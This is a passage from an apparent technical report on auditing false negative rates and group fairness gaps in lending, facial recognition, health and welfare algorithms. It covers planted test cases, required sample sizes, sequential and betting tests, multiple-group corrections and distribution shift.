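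De-Arteaga and others suggest treating a case as negative when several experts consistently reject it, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. This may be reasonable for training a model, but it is a poor basis for an audit. If every loan officer refuses creditworthy people from a certain neighbourhood, the method counts those people as defaulters, and the audit misses the false negatives.

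An auditor can instead calculate the FNR under a range of assumptions about how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If between 30% and 60% of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, the FNR is between 18% and 31%. The lender would exceed a 15% limit throughout that range, but could reply that the true share was only 20%, which would put the FNR below the limit.

Liu and colleagues show that an auditor can sometimes prove, whatever the missing outcomes are, that another algorithm would be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in their selection rates. Their result does not cover gaps in true positive rates.

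### Planting known positives

In detection tasks, an examiner can add cases whose true label is known. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has done this for live facial recognition, which compares faces on a street camera with a police watchlist. A false negative occurs when someone on the watchlist walks past the camera without triggering an alert. Police cannot count false negatives in normal use because they don't know which people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed.

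*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test in which 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies, mixed with the crowds at four police deployments in London and one in Cardiff in July and August 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later ran the video against a watchlist containing the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 police custody photographs. The barcode scans showed which of roughly 4,000 walks should have produced an alert. To count false alerts, NPL ran the video again without the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist. It ignored alerts for other people in the crowd because it had no way to tell whether they were correct.

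At the default threshold of 0.60, the TPR was 89% and the FPR was 0.3%. The FPR would be about 0.017% with a more typical watchlist of 10,000 photographs.

| | Volunteers | TPR | Volunteers with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98 | 91% | 4 |
| Black | 111 | 86% | 3 |
| White | 170 | 89% | 0 |

The software recognised Black women least often, on 83% of their walks, compared with 90% for everyone else. Mansfield nevertheless rated the TPR as equitable across sex and ethnicity, because this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). But the data are consistent with a true gap of anything from zero to 14 points, so they could not support a certificate that the gap is below 5 points. The 4,000 walks also provide less evidence than they seem to, because the same people walked past repeatedly and only 60 of those people were Black women.

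Planted cases must also resemble real ones. The volunteers had new, high-quality photographs on the watchlist, and NPL had asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Two tests of another program, made by Corsight, show how much the conditions can matter. National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused the 2022 video and found a TPR of 89% at a threshold of 55. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that University of Cambridge researchers tested the program with 188 actors who walked past live cameras. At the same threshold, it recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The FNR was therefore 11%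 in one test and 49% in the other.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that both tests found the program best at recognising Black men, but only the Cambridge researchers found the difference statistically significant. A high TPR benefits a group in lending, but here it means that wanted people in the group are more likely to be caught, so the press reported it as bias against Black people. Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge study, but later decided that a threshold of 55 was fair. It relied partly on its own records, which showed no disparity in what happened after an alert but do not include anyone the program missed.

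### Equal true positive rates, unequal false matches

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has also tested the program that UK police use to search custody photographs for a suspect's face. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in a test database of about 180,000, and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs were not. A search for someone who is not in the database is a false positive if it returns a match above the threshold.

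| | TPR at 0.8 | FPR at 0.8 | TPR at 0.9 | FPR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99.4% | 4.0% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Black | 99.2% | 5.5% | 86.9% | 0% |
| White | 98.7% | 0.04% | 91.3% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, these averages would easily meet an FNR limit of 10% and a TPR gap limit of 5 points, even though searches for Black volunteers produced false matches over 100 times as often as searches for white volunteers. At 0.9, the false matches disappear, but the TPR gap grows to 11 points, so the program fails. An audit that checked only these two limits would therefore favour the threshold that puts more innocent people under suspicion. Anyone whose photograph is in the database is at risk, since they could appear as a false match.

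*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 and reversed the decision a month later, after the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Those figures did not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so police did not know how far the false negative rate had risen.

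The Home Office says the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, if that person is in the database. This figure comes from clear photographs of volunteers, whereas police often search with images from security cameras or doorbells. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that the search was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). A better program may remove the conflict between lowering false negatives and lowering false positives. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that a program from Idemia, intended for a new national service, had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in every group over a range of thresholds.

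### Measuring against the wrong outcome

Even complete records can give a misleading FNR if they record the wrong outcome. In 2019, Obermeyer and others examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, not their medical need. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) explains that health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Choosing patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

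Such an algorithm could pass an audit. Suppose 200 white patients and 200 Black patients need extra care, and the algorithm flags 90% of those who will have high costs and flags nobody else.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Need extra care | 200 | 200 |
| Need extra care and will have high costs | 160 | 100 |
| Flagged | 144 | 90 |
| TPR measured against cost | 90% | 90% |
| TPR measured against need | 72% | 45% |

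If the auditor treats high cost as the positive label, the FNR is 10% and the gap between groups is zero, but the gap is 27 points when measured against need. More cost data would only make the misleading figure more precise. To find the problem, the auditor needs a second measure, such as the number of chronic illnesses, for at least a sample of patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to name any substitute measure and explain why it represents the real goal.

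### Missing and inferred group membership

Checking the TPR gap also requires each person's group, which many applicants do not state. Auditors sometimes infer it from names and addresses, and the mistakes usually make the gap look smaller. Let w_a be the share of the people classified as group A who really belong to B, and w_b the reverse, counting only creditworthy applicants. If these mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions,

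measured gap = (1 − w_a − w_b) × true gap.

If the true gap is 10 points and a quarter of each group is misclassified, the measured gap is 5 points, so the lender would appear to meet a 5-point limit.

The auditor will instead overestimate the gap if the members of a group who are easiest to classify are also treated worst. Suppose the lender accepts 90% of creditworthy applicants in group A. Half of group B's creditworthy applicants live in mostly-B neighbourhoods, and the lender accepts 70% of them. It accepts 90% of the half who live elsewhere. The acceptance rate for group B's creditworthy applicants is therefore 80%, and the true gap is 10 points. An auditor who classifies only the residents of mostly-B neighbourhoods as B will measure a gap of 20 points.

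Auditors can also blame missing group data for instability that has other causes. In a benchmark from *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), removing group labels changed 37.3% of an audit's recommendations, but repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed 53.8%.

### Where false negatives come to light

How well an auditor can measure the FNR depends largely on what the system is for.

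| Use | A false negative | How it can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | A missed tumour | The patient later develops symptoms |
| Forecasting mass killings | A killing the system did not predict | The killing takes place |
| Lending | A rejected applicant who would have repaid | The lender accepts some rejected applicants at random |
| Screening job applicants | A rejected applicant who would have done well | The employer hires some rejected applicants at random |
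| Labelling documents | A relevant document the system did not flag | People read a sample of unflagged documents |
| Live facial recognition | A person on the watchlist who triggers no alert | Examiners plant volunteers in the crowd |
| Detention before trial | A detained person who would not have reoffended | Only indirectly, by comparing judges |
| Withdrawing life support | A patient who would have recovered | It cannot |

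In the first two uses, false negatives usually become known without any effort to find them, though this may take years, and a slow-growing tumour may never cause symptoms. In the next four, an auditor can look for them, but someone has to pay for the loans, hires, readers or volunteers this requires.

The last two cases differ because the only direct test would be unethical. A court cannot release defendants it considers dangerous to measure its errors, although differences between judges may narrow the range of possible error rates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of doctors who predict whether a comatose patient will recover. If they withdraw life support, they never learn whether they were wrong. If a regulator set a 10% limit on such mistakes, no auditor could check whether the doctors met it.

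## How many labelled cases an audit needs

When an auditor can learn the true outcomes, by planting volunteers, funding a loan lottery or waiting for a diagnosis, they can test the standard by drawing positives at random from each group, giving them to the system and counting the rejections. This works however the developer built the system, with or without a Neyman-Pearson method. Each randomly drawn positive has a chance of rejection equal to the group's FNR, so the number of rejections follows a binomial distribution. Black-box access is probably enough to measure such rates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues about New York's hiring audits.

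### A bound on the FNR

Suppose the FNR limit is 15% and the auditor draws 100 creditworthy applicants from one group. A lender with a true FNR of exactly 15% would reject 8 or fewer of them in 2.8% of samples, and 9 or fewer in 5.5%. With a 5% allowance for error, the auditor can therefore certify the lender only if it rejects at most 8. A lender exactly at the limit would reject 22 or more in 3.9% of samples, so 22 rejections are enough to show a violation.

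| Rejected, out of 100 | What the sample shows |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | The FNR is below 15% |
| 9 to 21 | Neither |
| 22 or more | The FNR is above 15% |

The middle row covers most results that a real lender is likely to produce.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

If a lender rejects 14 of the 100 applicants, it passes under a rule that requires the auditor to show a violation but fails under one that requires someone to show compliance. In small audits, the choice of rule usually affects the result more than the data do.

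With 100 cases, both rules often give the wrong result. Under the rule that requires the auditor to show a violation, a lender with a true FNR of 20% passes about 65% of the time. Under the rule that requires compliance to be shown, a lender with a true FNR of 10%, well inside the limit, passes only 32% of the time. That second lender would need a sample of about 280 creditworthy applicants to have an 80% chance of passing.

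The rule also affects how much data a company hands over. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that a company presumed compliant has no reason to supply evidence, since evidence can only hurt it, while a company presumed non-compliant has a strong reason to supply it. The rules for New York's Local Law 144 require enough historical data to make an audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify the hypothesis to test or the period the data must cover. A statistically significant result can only reject a hypothesis, so if the hypothesis is that the tool is unbiased, an unbiased tool may never produce one, however much data the employer provides.

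Some published methods certify a system as fair unless the data show otherwise. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data do not rule out a disparity of zero. Suppose a lender has an FNR of 10% in one group and 20% in the other. With 50 creditworthy applicants per group, an ordinary significance test misses the difference about 70% of the time, so the lender would usually get the certificate. With 500 per group, it would almost never get one. A company that wants the certificate therefore has an incentive to supply as little data as possible.

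A follow-up, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), tests against a tolerance instead of zero. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the disparity and declares a violation if the bound is above the tolerance. A bound between zero and the tolerance means that a disparity exists but may be small enough to allow. To show compliance, the auditor would need an upper bound below the tolerance. The paper also offers more sensitive tests for early warnings. At the settings in its simulations, the most sensitive test would eventually flag 12.6% of groups whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance, instead of the usual 5%. That rate may be acceptable if a flag only starts an inquiry, but not if it leads to a fine.

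Compliance also takes more cases to show than a flagrant violation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for selection rates, how small a group can be before even an extreme disparity proves nothing. For an FNR limit of 15%, two creditworthy applicants are enough to show a violation if the lender rejects both, because a compliant lender would do so at most 2.25% of the time. To show compliance, the auditor needs at least 19 and no rejections. (The formula is the one that gives the smallest calibration sample for building a classifier.)

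A standard meant to reassure the public should put the burden of proof on the company, but it then needs a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for companies with too few cases. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating groups with too few cases as unresolved. Its simulations detected the same 15-point disparity in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 cases and in about 95% when it had 120. For an unresolved group, an auditor can collect more data, merge similar groups, or examine how the system makes its decisions and which information it uses.

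### Sample sizes for the gap

The gap is harder to measure than either FNR, because both groups contribute sampling error. If the auditor has n_a positives from one group and n_b from the other, the standard error of the measured gap is

√( FNR_a(1 − FNR_a)/n_a + FNR_b(1 − FNR_b)/n_b ).

The auditor certifies the gap if the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below ε. The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve and holds the chance of a false certificate to about 5%. Suppose both groups have the same true FNR, f, and the auditor wants a compliant system to pass 80% of the time, a probability that statisticians call the power of the test. The number of positives required from each group is

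n = 2f(1 − f)(1.645 + 1.282)² / ε².

The value 1.282 corresponds to a 10% failure rate, half of the permitted 20%, because chance can push the measured gap too far in either direction. With f = 10% and ε = 5 points, n is 617.

The table shows how n changes with the limit and the true gap. Its last column assumes that the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population and that a tenth of its members are positives, so only one randomly drawn case in 100 is useful.

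| Limit on the gap | True FNRs | Positives per group | Random cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10% and 10% | 617 | 61,700 |
| 5 points | 9% and 11% | 1,235 | 123,500 |
| 5 points | 8% and 12% | 11,100 | 1.1 million |
| 2 points | 10% and 10% | 3,854 | 385,400 |

A lender with a true gap of 4 points meets a 5-point limit, but proving this takes 18 times as many positive cases as it would for a lender with no gap. In practice, companies held to a 5-point limit would therefore need to aim for a gap of 2 points or less.

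An auditor can reduce these numbers by using every positive in a random sample. The sample contains far more positives from the larger group, so using them all makes that group's FNR estimate more precise. If a tenth of the larger group are positives too, the first row requires only 343 positives from the smaller group, or about 34,300 random cases. Sampling each group separately reduces the total further, to about 12,340 people, with 6,170 from each group. Lending audits need fewer cases because positives are common. In a group where half of the applicants are creditworthy, about 1,230 applicants contain 617 positives.

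The number of positives in the smaller group matters, not the group's total size, as Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) explain in *KAISEN*. Positives can be scarce even in a large data set. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) uses 19,938 test records of hospital stays by patients with diabetes, where the positives are patients readmitted within 30 days. Some comparisons of TPRs by race rest on groups with only 43 and 31 positives. Even if both groups had FNRs as low as 10%, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their TPRs would be about 14 percentage points either way.

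Small companies may be unable to pass. If both groups have an FNR of 10% and fewer than about 195 positives each, 1.645 standard errors are more than 5 points, so a lender fails even if the measured gap is zero. A community bank could combine several years of loans, but its applicants or its model may have changed over that time.

An auditor who compares the measured gap with the limit and ignores sampling error can reach different verdicts on the same model. Zhang and Chu ran fixed models on different chips and at different levels of numerical precision. One test used a language model with 24 billion parameters to classify people as employed or not. At full precision, its selection rates for men and women differed by 5.7 points, so it failed a 5-point limit. In a compressed format that companies use to save money, the difference was 4.2 points, so it passed. At the thresholds fixed in advance,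 every verdict that changed in the study involved a gap whose confidence interval contained the limit. An auditor who required the whole interval to be below the limit would have certified neither version.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

The calculation above fixes the sample size in advance, which wastes effort when a system is far from the limit. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested an auditor that checks cases one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. After each case, it finds the best-fitting pair of group rates with a gap above 5 points and the best-fitting pair with a gap of 5 points or less. It reports a violation when the first pair fits the data 16 times as well as the second, and compliance when the first fits only about a fifth as well. If neither happens within 4,000 cases,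 or before the data run out, the audit is inconclusive.

The audited systems were small neural networks that predict income, and the groups were men and women. One set of models used 2018 census survey records from California, and the other used the Adult census records. The researchers ran each audit 20 times, with the cases in a different random order each time.

| Data and model | Criterion | True gap (points) | Violation | Compliance | Inconclusive | Average cases used |
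|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, larger model | Selection rate | 9.2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| California, smaller model | Selection rate | 8.9 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 2,412 |
| Adult, larger model | Selection rate | 17.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| Adult, smaller model | Selection rate | 17.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 215 |
| California, larger model | Equal opportunity | 2.0 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2,711 |
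| California, smaller model | Equal opportunity | 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1,257 |
| Adult, larger model | Equal opportunity | 7.5 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| Adult, smaller model | Equal opportunity | 8.2 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2,492 |

Stopping early saves many labelled cases when the gap is large. On the Adult data, about 200 cases were enough to detect the difference in selection rates. The equal opportunity audits of the same models were inconclusive in 70% to 80% of runs, although both models broke the 5-point limit. Only 2 of the 160 runs gave a wrong verdict. The table understates how many cases the equal opportunity audits need, because the researchers first removed all the negatives. An auditor who had to find the positives among ordinary cases would need considerably more than 2,700.

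Pitsiorlas and colleagues also compared this auditor with one that always uses its whole budget. The second auditor reached the correct verdict on equal opportunity in every Adult run, but that result means little because it used all 3,362 positives in the Adult test data, and the researchers had calculated the true gap from those same positives.

Some selection rate audits needed at least two thirds fewer cases when the auditor could see the model's scores as well as its decisions, but equal opportunity audits showed no consistent gain. Audits based on scores measure the difference in the groups' average scores, and two groups can have equal average scores but different TPRs.

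An audit of selection rates needs no outcome labels, but it can miss a large gap in TPRs. The researchers also trained a model on the Adult data to have equal selection rates for men and women. On the full test data, its selection rates differed by 0.4 percentage points and its TPRs by 32.3 percentage points.

### Testing by betting

Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping limits from a classical test of two exactly specified hypotheses, and they do not claim that the limits hold the error rate to 5% here. Every look at the data is another chance to be misled. An auditor who tests a fresh batch of cases each month at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result, has a 64% chance of wrongly accusing a perfectly fair system within 20 months.

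Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this by having the auditor bet that the system is unfair. In each round, the auditor draws one creditworthy applicant from each group. Let D be 1 if the lender accepts only A's applicant, −1 if it accepts only B's, and 0 if it treats both alike. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it each round by

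1 + λD,

where λ is a stake chosen from earlier rounds, between −½ and ½. With λ = 0.3, the auditor gains 30% when the lender accepts only A's applicant and loses 30% when it accepts only B's.

If the TPRs are equal, D averages zero and the auditor cannot make money on average, whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 to 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every case, stop whenever wealth reaches 20, and still accuse a fair system at most 5% of the time.

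To allow for a tolerance ε, the auditor plays two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts ε from D in each. The auditor declares a violation if the wealth in either game reaches 40. The stake in these games must never be negative, because a negative stake is a bet that the gap is within the tolerance and would make money on a compliant lender. The range that Chugg and colleagues give for λ allows negative stakes, so an auditor who follows it literally loses the guarantee.

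The number of pairs of applicants needed for a verdict depends on how far the gap in FNRs exceeds the tolerance. If the FNRs are 10% and 25% and the tolerance is 5 points, an auditor who bets the best constant stake reaches a wealth of 40 after about 200 pairs. If the FNRs are 10% and 17%, it takes more than 4,000 pairs. A real auditor needs somewhat more because they have to learn the best stake during the audit.

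In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting method usually detected unfairness sooner than a standard test properly corrected for repeated looks at the data. The uncorrected standard test was sometimes faster, but it produced far more false alarms than intended.

The betting method that Chugg and colleagues present can show a violation but not compliance, since an auditor whose wealth stays low may only have lacked data. To show compliance, the auditor could reverse the bets, staking money on the gap being smaller than ε in each direction. With FNRs of 10% in both groups and a 5-point limit, each bet would need about 440 pairs for its wealth to reach 20. Because both bets have to succeed, certification needs no fewer cases than a fixed sample of 617 per group, but the auditor may stop at any time. A lender that leaves a system running for years needs that freedom even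 more, since its applicants may change.

### Many groups

An auditor who checks many groups will find some that look bad by chance. With ten groups whose FNRs are all exactly at the limit, separate tests at 5% wrongly flag at least one group 40% of the time.

In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues also address this problem. They give every case in the sample a weight and calculate how far the weights must depart from equality for the group's disparity to equal the tolerance. The data are compatible with compliance only if a small adjustment is enough. In large samples the size of the adjustment follows a known distribution, which yields a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong from a group whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance. The method does not assume that the data follow any particular distribution. In one simulation with two groups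 and 4,000 cases, its 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a method by Cherian and Candès that repeatedly resamples the data.

Tang and colleagues then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. It sorts the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 5% × k/m, where k is its position, and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose ten groups have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.030, and the other six are above 0.05. The first four cut-offs are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the auditor flags three groups. Separate tests at the 5% level would flag four. On average, at most 5% of the procedure's flags are false. The proof of this limit covers groups that do not overlap, so it does not apply to an audit that tests both women and older women.

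Tang and colleagues used COMPAS data to compare each group's precision with that for white defendants. They allowed a difference of one point and flagged Black men under 25, for whom a high-risk label was more often correct.

Comparing every pair of groups increases the number of tests. Chugg and colleagues reduce it by comparing each group only with the next one on a list. This works when the audit tests for exact equality, but not when it allows a tolerance. If three groups have FNRs of 10%, 14% and 18%, adjacent groups differ by 4 points, but the first and last differ by 8.

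If a certificate requires every group to pass its own test, adding groups does not increase the chance of a false certificate, but it makes it harder for a compliant system to pass. A non-compliant system has at least one group over the limit, and that group passes at most 5% of the time. If each of ten groups in a compliant system has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time. With a 15% limit and a true FNR of 10%, each group needs about 280 positives to have an 80% chance of passing, and about 570 for all ten to have an 80% chance of passing together.

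Auditors can also search for groups that nobody listed in advance. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), the auditor chooses which group to sample next based on the results so far. The auditor's claim that they can find a failing group is also a hypothesis, which the data can reject once the auditor has used an agreed number of cases. This stops an auditor from keeping a company under suspicion indefinitely because the next group might fail.

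### Repeated attempts, and who holds the sample

A company that fails an audit can adjust its model slightly and try again, or hire several auditors and publish the best result. If a non-compliant system has a 5% chance of passing each fresh test, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of 5 tests and a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20.

A ban on retries would be unfair, since a compliant system with an 80% chance of passing fails one audit in five. A regulator could instead make each attempt stricter than the last. If the permitted chance of wrongly passing a non-compliant system is 2.5% on the first attempt and halves with each retry, the total chance stays below 5% for any number of attempts. With a 5-point gap limit and FNRs of 10%, the first attempt then needs 757 positives per group and the fifth about 1,290. Companies would have to register each audit before it starts,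 because otherwise they could hide failed attempts and present a later one as the first.

Retesting on the same cases is worse. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that reusing data across audits invalidates the usual guarantees. A lender that learns which 60 creditworthy applicants it wrongly rejected can change its model to accept those 60 without treating anyone else better. Each test therefore needs cases the company has not seen, and someone has to pay to find out their outcomes.

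The company should not choose the sample, mainly because a lender that bears the burden of proof has a motive to supply not only plenty of data but also easy cases, such as applicants with long credit records. The auditor should draw the cases at random from a complete log of applications, including the rejected ones, and fix the sample size and the test before seeing any decisions. Given what Zhang and Chu found, the system should run exactly as it does for real applicants, down to the numerical precision.

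The auditor or the regulator should then hold the outcomes and tell the lender only the error counts for each group. But a lender that cannot see the cases cannot challenge a wrong label or an unrepresentative sample. The lender could inspect the cases after the verdict if no later audit reuses them. A new audit of the gap would then need another 617 creditworthy applicants from each group.

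## What the guarantee is worth when deployment data differ from the audit data

An auditor who tests a lender on 617 creditworthy applicants from each group learns how the lender treats people like them. The lender will use the same thresholds on next year's applicants, who may live in other cities or apply after a rise in unemployment. Some of these changes don't affect the audit result, but others can double the gap in true positive rates even though the lender has altered nothing.

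### The step that needs i.i.d. data

The umbrella algorithm sets the threshold at T(k), the k-th smallest score among n past defaulters. In their proof, Tong and colleagues write F(t) for the share of defaulters who score t or less. A new defaulter gets a loan by scoring above the threshold, so the true FPR is

1 − F(T(k)).

This step assumes that new defaulters' scores follow the same distribution as the calibration scores. If they follow a different distribution, H, the FPR in deployment is 1 − H(T(k)), and the proof does not limit it. The remaining steps only count how many calibration scores fall below the cut-off that F implies.

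Without the assumption, the lender can be confident only that its threshold would have kept the FPR below 10% among the kind of people who supplied the calibration scores. It can extend this guarantee to new applicants only if it knows how far H can be from F. For example, if the two differ by at most 3 percentage points at every score, the FPR is at most 13%. But the lender cannot measure that difference without a sample of new defaulters, which it could use to measure the FPR directly.

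The formula for v(k) also assumes that the n scores are independent draws. Suppose the 100 calibration cases come from 20 households of five people, and everyone in a household has the same score. For an FPR limit of 10%, the algorithm picks the 96th smallest score, which is that of the highest-scoring household. The threshold breaks the limit if all 20 households fall below the true cut-off, which happens with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. This is five times the 2.4% that the formula gives.

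Tong and colleagues list the i.i.d. requirement as a limitation of their algorithm. Fan and colleagues assume that the data are i.i.d. separately for the repayers and the defaulters in each group. Their simpler algorithm, which uses a single pair of floors, limits the FPR in each group, so its FPR guarantee holds however the group sizes change. The guarantee of the version with several pairs of floors depends on the mix of groups.

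### Base rates and group sizes

In the Gaussian example, the rule that meets both limits accepts applicants above 3.20 in group a and above 2.53 in group b. In the table, the thresholds stay the same but the applicants change.

| Change | FNR in a | FNR in b | Gap (points) | Overall FNR | Overall FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 31.2% | 10 | 26.2% | 10.0% |
| Defaulters twice as common in both groups | 21.2% | 31.2% | 10 | 26.2% | 10.0% |
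| Group b grows from 50% to 80% of defaulters | 21.2% | 31.2% | 10 | 26.2% | 16.0% |
| Group b grows from 50% to 80% of repayers | 21.2% | 31.2% | 10 | 29.2% | 10.0% |
| Average of b's repayers falls from 4 to 3 | 21.2% | 43.8% | 23 | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| All four averages fall by 1 | 57.9% | 43.8% | 14 | 50.9% | 6.0% |
| A fifth of those who would have defaulted now repay | 34.3% | 39.3% | 5 | 36.8% | 10.0% |

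If only the base rate changes, the error rates stay the same, and Fan and colleagues proved that the best pair of thresholds does too. But in the example, the share of the lender's accepted applicants who default rises from about 12% to 21% if defaulters become twice as common relative to repayers.

That proof assumes each group's share of all repayers and share of all defaulters stay the same. If the two groups are the same size and the default rate rises from 50% to 80% only in group b, b's share of defaulters grows and the overall FPR rises to 12.3%.

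The proof also assumes that repayers still look like the repayers in the audit data, and defaulters like the defaulters. This assumption fits illness better than lending. An epidemic can increase the number of patients without changing their symptoms, but in a recession, people who would otherwise have repaid begin to default, so defaulters come to look more like repayers.

When group b grows to 80% of defaulters, no individual's chance of getting a loan changes. The false positive rate rises to 16% because a larger share of defaulters now belongs to the group where the lender makes more mistakes.

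The same thing can happen to the FNR, and here the gap limit helps. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define fairness by how little a classifier's results change when the mix of groups changes. If group b makes up a share π of the positives, the overall TPR is

TPR_a + π · (TPR_b − TPR_a).

Equal opportunity holds exactly when the overall TPR does not depend on π, group b's share of actual positives. Otherwise, the overall TPR changes by the gap between the groups' TPRs multiplied by the change in π. With a 10-point gap, a rise in b's share from 50% to 80% adds 3 points to the FNR, as in the table. With a gap of at most 5 points, the same rise could add at most 1.5 points.

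The gap limit in the audit standard therefore also protects the limit on false negatives, a benefit separate from fairness between groups. A lender with an overall FNR of 13% and a gap of 5 points would stay within a 15% limit after such a change. Taturyan and colleagues use the idea to train classifiers that stay reliable whatever the future mix of groups. Their result assumes that positives within each group look the same as before.

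### Changes within a group

That assumption fails if the lender starts advertising to younger people and group b's new applicants are creditworthy but have shorter records. In the table, the average measurement of b's repayers falls from 4 to 3. The lender now rejects 43.8% of them, and the gap rises from 10 to 23 points.

A change that affects everyone equally can reverse which group is at a disadvantage. If a credit bureau revises its formula and all four averages fall by 1, another 37% of group a's repayers drop below the threshold, compared with 13% of b's, because the measurements of a's repayers are closer together. Group a then has the higher FNR, whereas an audit before the change would have found b at a disadvantage.

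### Outcomes that change

The applicants may stay the same while their outcomes change. Suppose the economy improves, and a fifth of the people who would have defaulted now repay, whatever their measurements. Most of them scored below the thresholds, so their rejections, which used to be correct, are now false negatives. The overall FNR rises from 26.2% to 36.8%, which means a strong economy can make a lender fail a limit on false negatives.

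A recession has the opposite effect. If a fifth of the applicants who would have repaid default instead, the FNR does not change but the FPR doubles to 21%. In both cases, an auditor who monitored only the applicants' scores would not notice the change. The auditor could also get a false alarm, because a change in the base rate alters the distribution of scores without affecting either error rate.

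A new definition of default can also reclassify some repayers as defaulters, for example if a regulator lowers the cut-off from 90 days without payment to 60.

### Applicants who adapt and opponents who evade

People also respond to the system. Suppose credit advisers work mainly with group a and teach its repayers to raise their measurements by 1. In the Gaussian example, group a's FNR falls to 3.6% and the gap grows to 28 points, although the lender treats nobody in b worse than before. If defaulters in b learn to do this instead, the overall FPR rises to 15%, but the FNR and the gap stay the same, so an audit of those two measures would not reveal the change.

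Evasion is a harder problem in detection tasks, where a positive is a case that the system should find and that the person behind it may want to hide. An FNR from a random sample of past cases is of little use against an opponent who chooses the new ones. For example, a malware detector may have an FNR of 5% on past programs, whose writers did not know the detector. A new attacker can test variants against it until one gets through. If each variant has an independent 5% chance, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of success. The attacker then sends out only the successful variant, and the detector misses every copy.

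### Decisions that shape later data

A lender can also undermine its own guarantee by recalibrating. Suppose it sets a threshold that rejects 10% of repayers, then a year later sets a new one using only the people who repaid during that year. Everyone in that sample scored above the old threshold, so a new threshold that rejects the lowest 10% of them rejects 19% of all repayers, even if the applicants have not changed. The true FNR is 27% after the third round and 41% after the fifth, although the FNR measured on each new sample is still 10%. The lender can avoid this by accepting some low-scoring applicants at random and including them in the calibration sample, with extra weight because it accepted only a few of them.

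Rejections can also change the applicants. Someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, so a group with a high FNR this year may have lower scores next year.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam found and corrected a bias in Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, but a different bias appeared when the model was used. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests that followed. A positive here is an application that warrants investigation, so an honest applicant flagged by the model is a false positive.

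The training data already differed from the population. More than half of the past cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. The city also admitted that the labels left room for subjective judgement.

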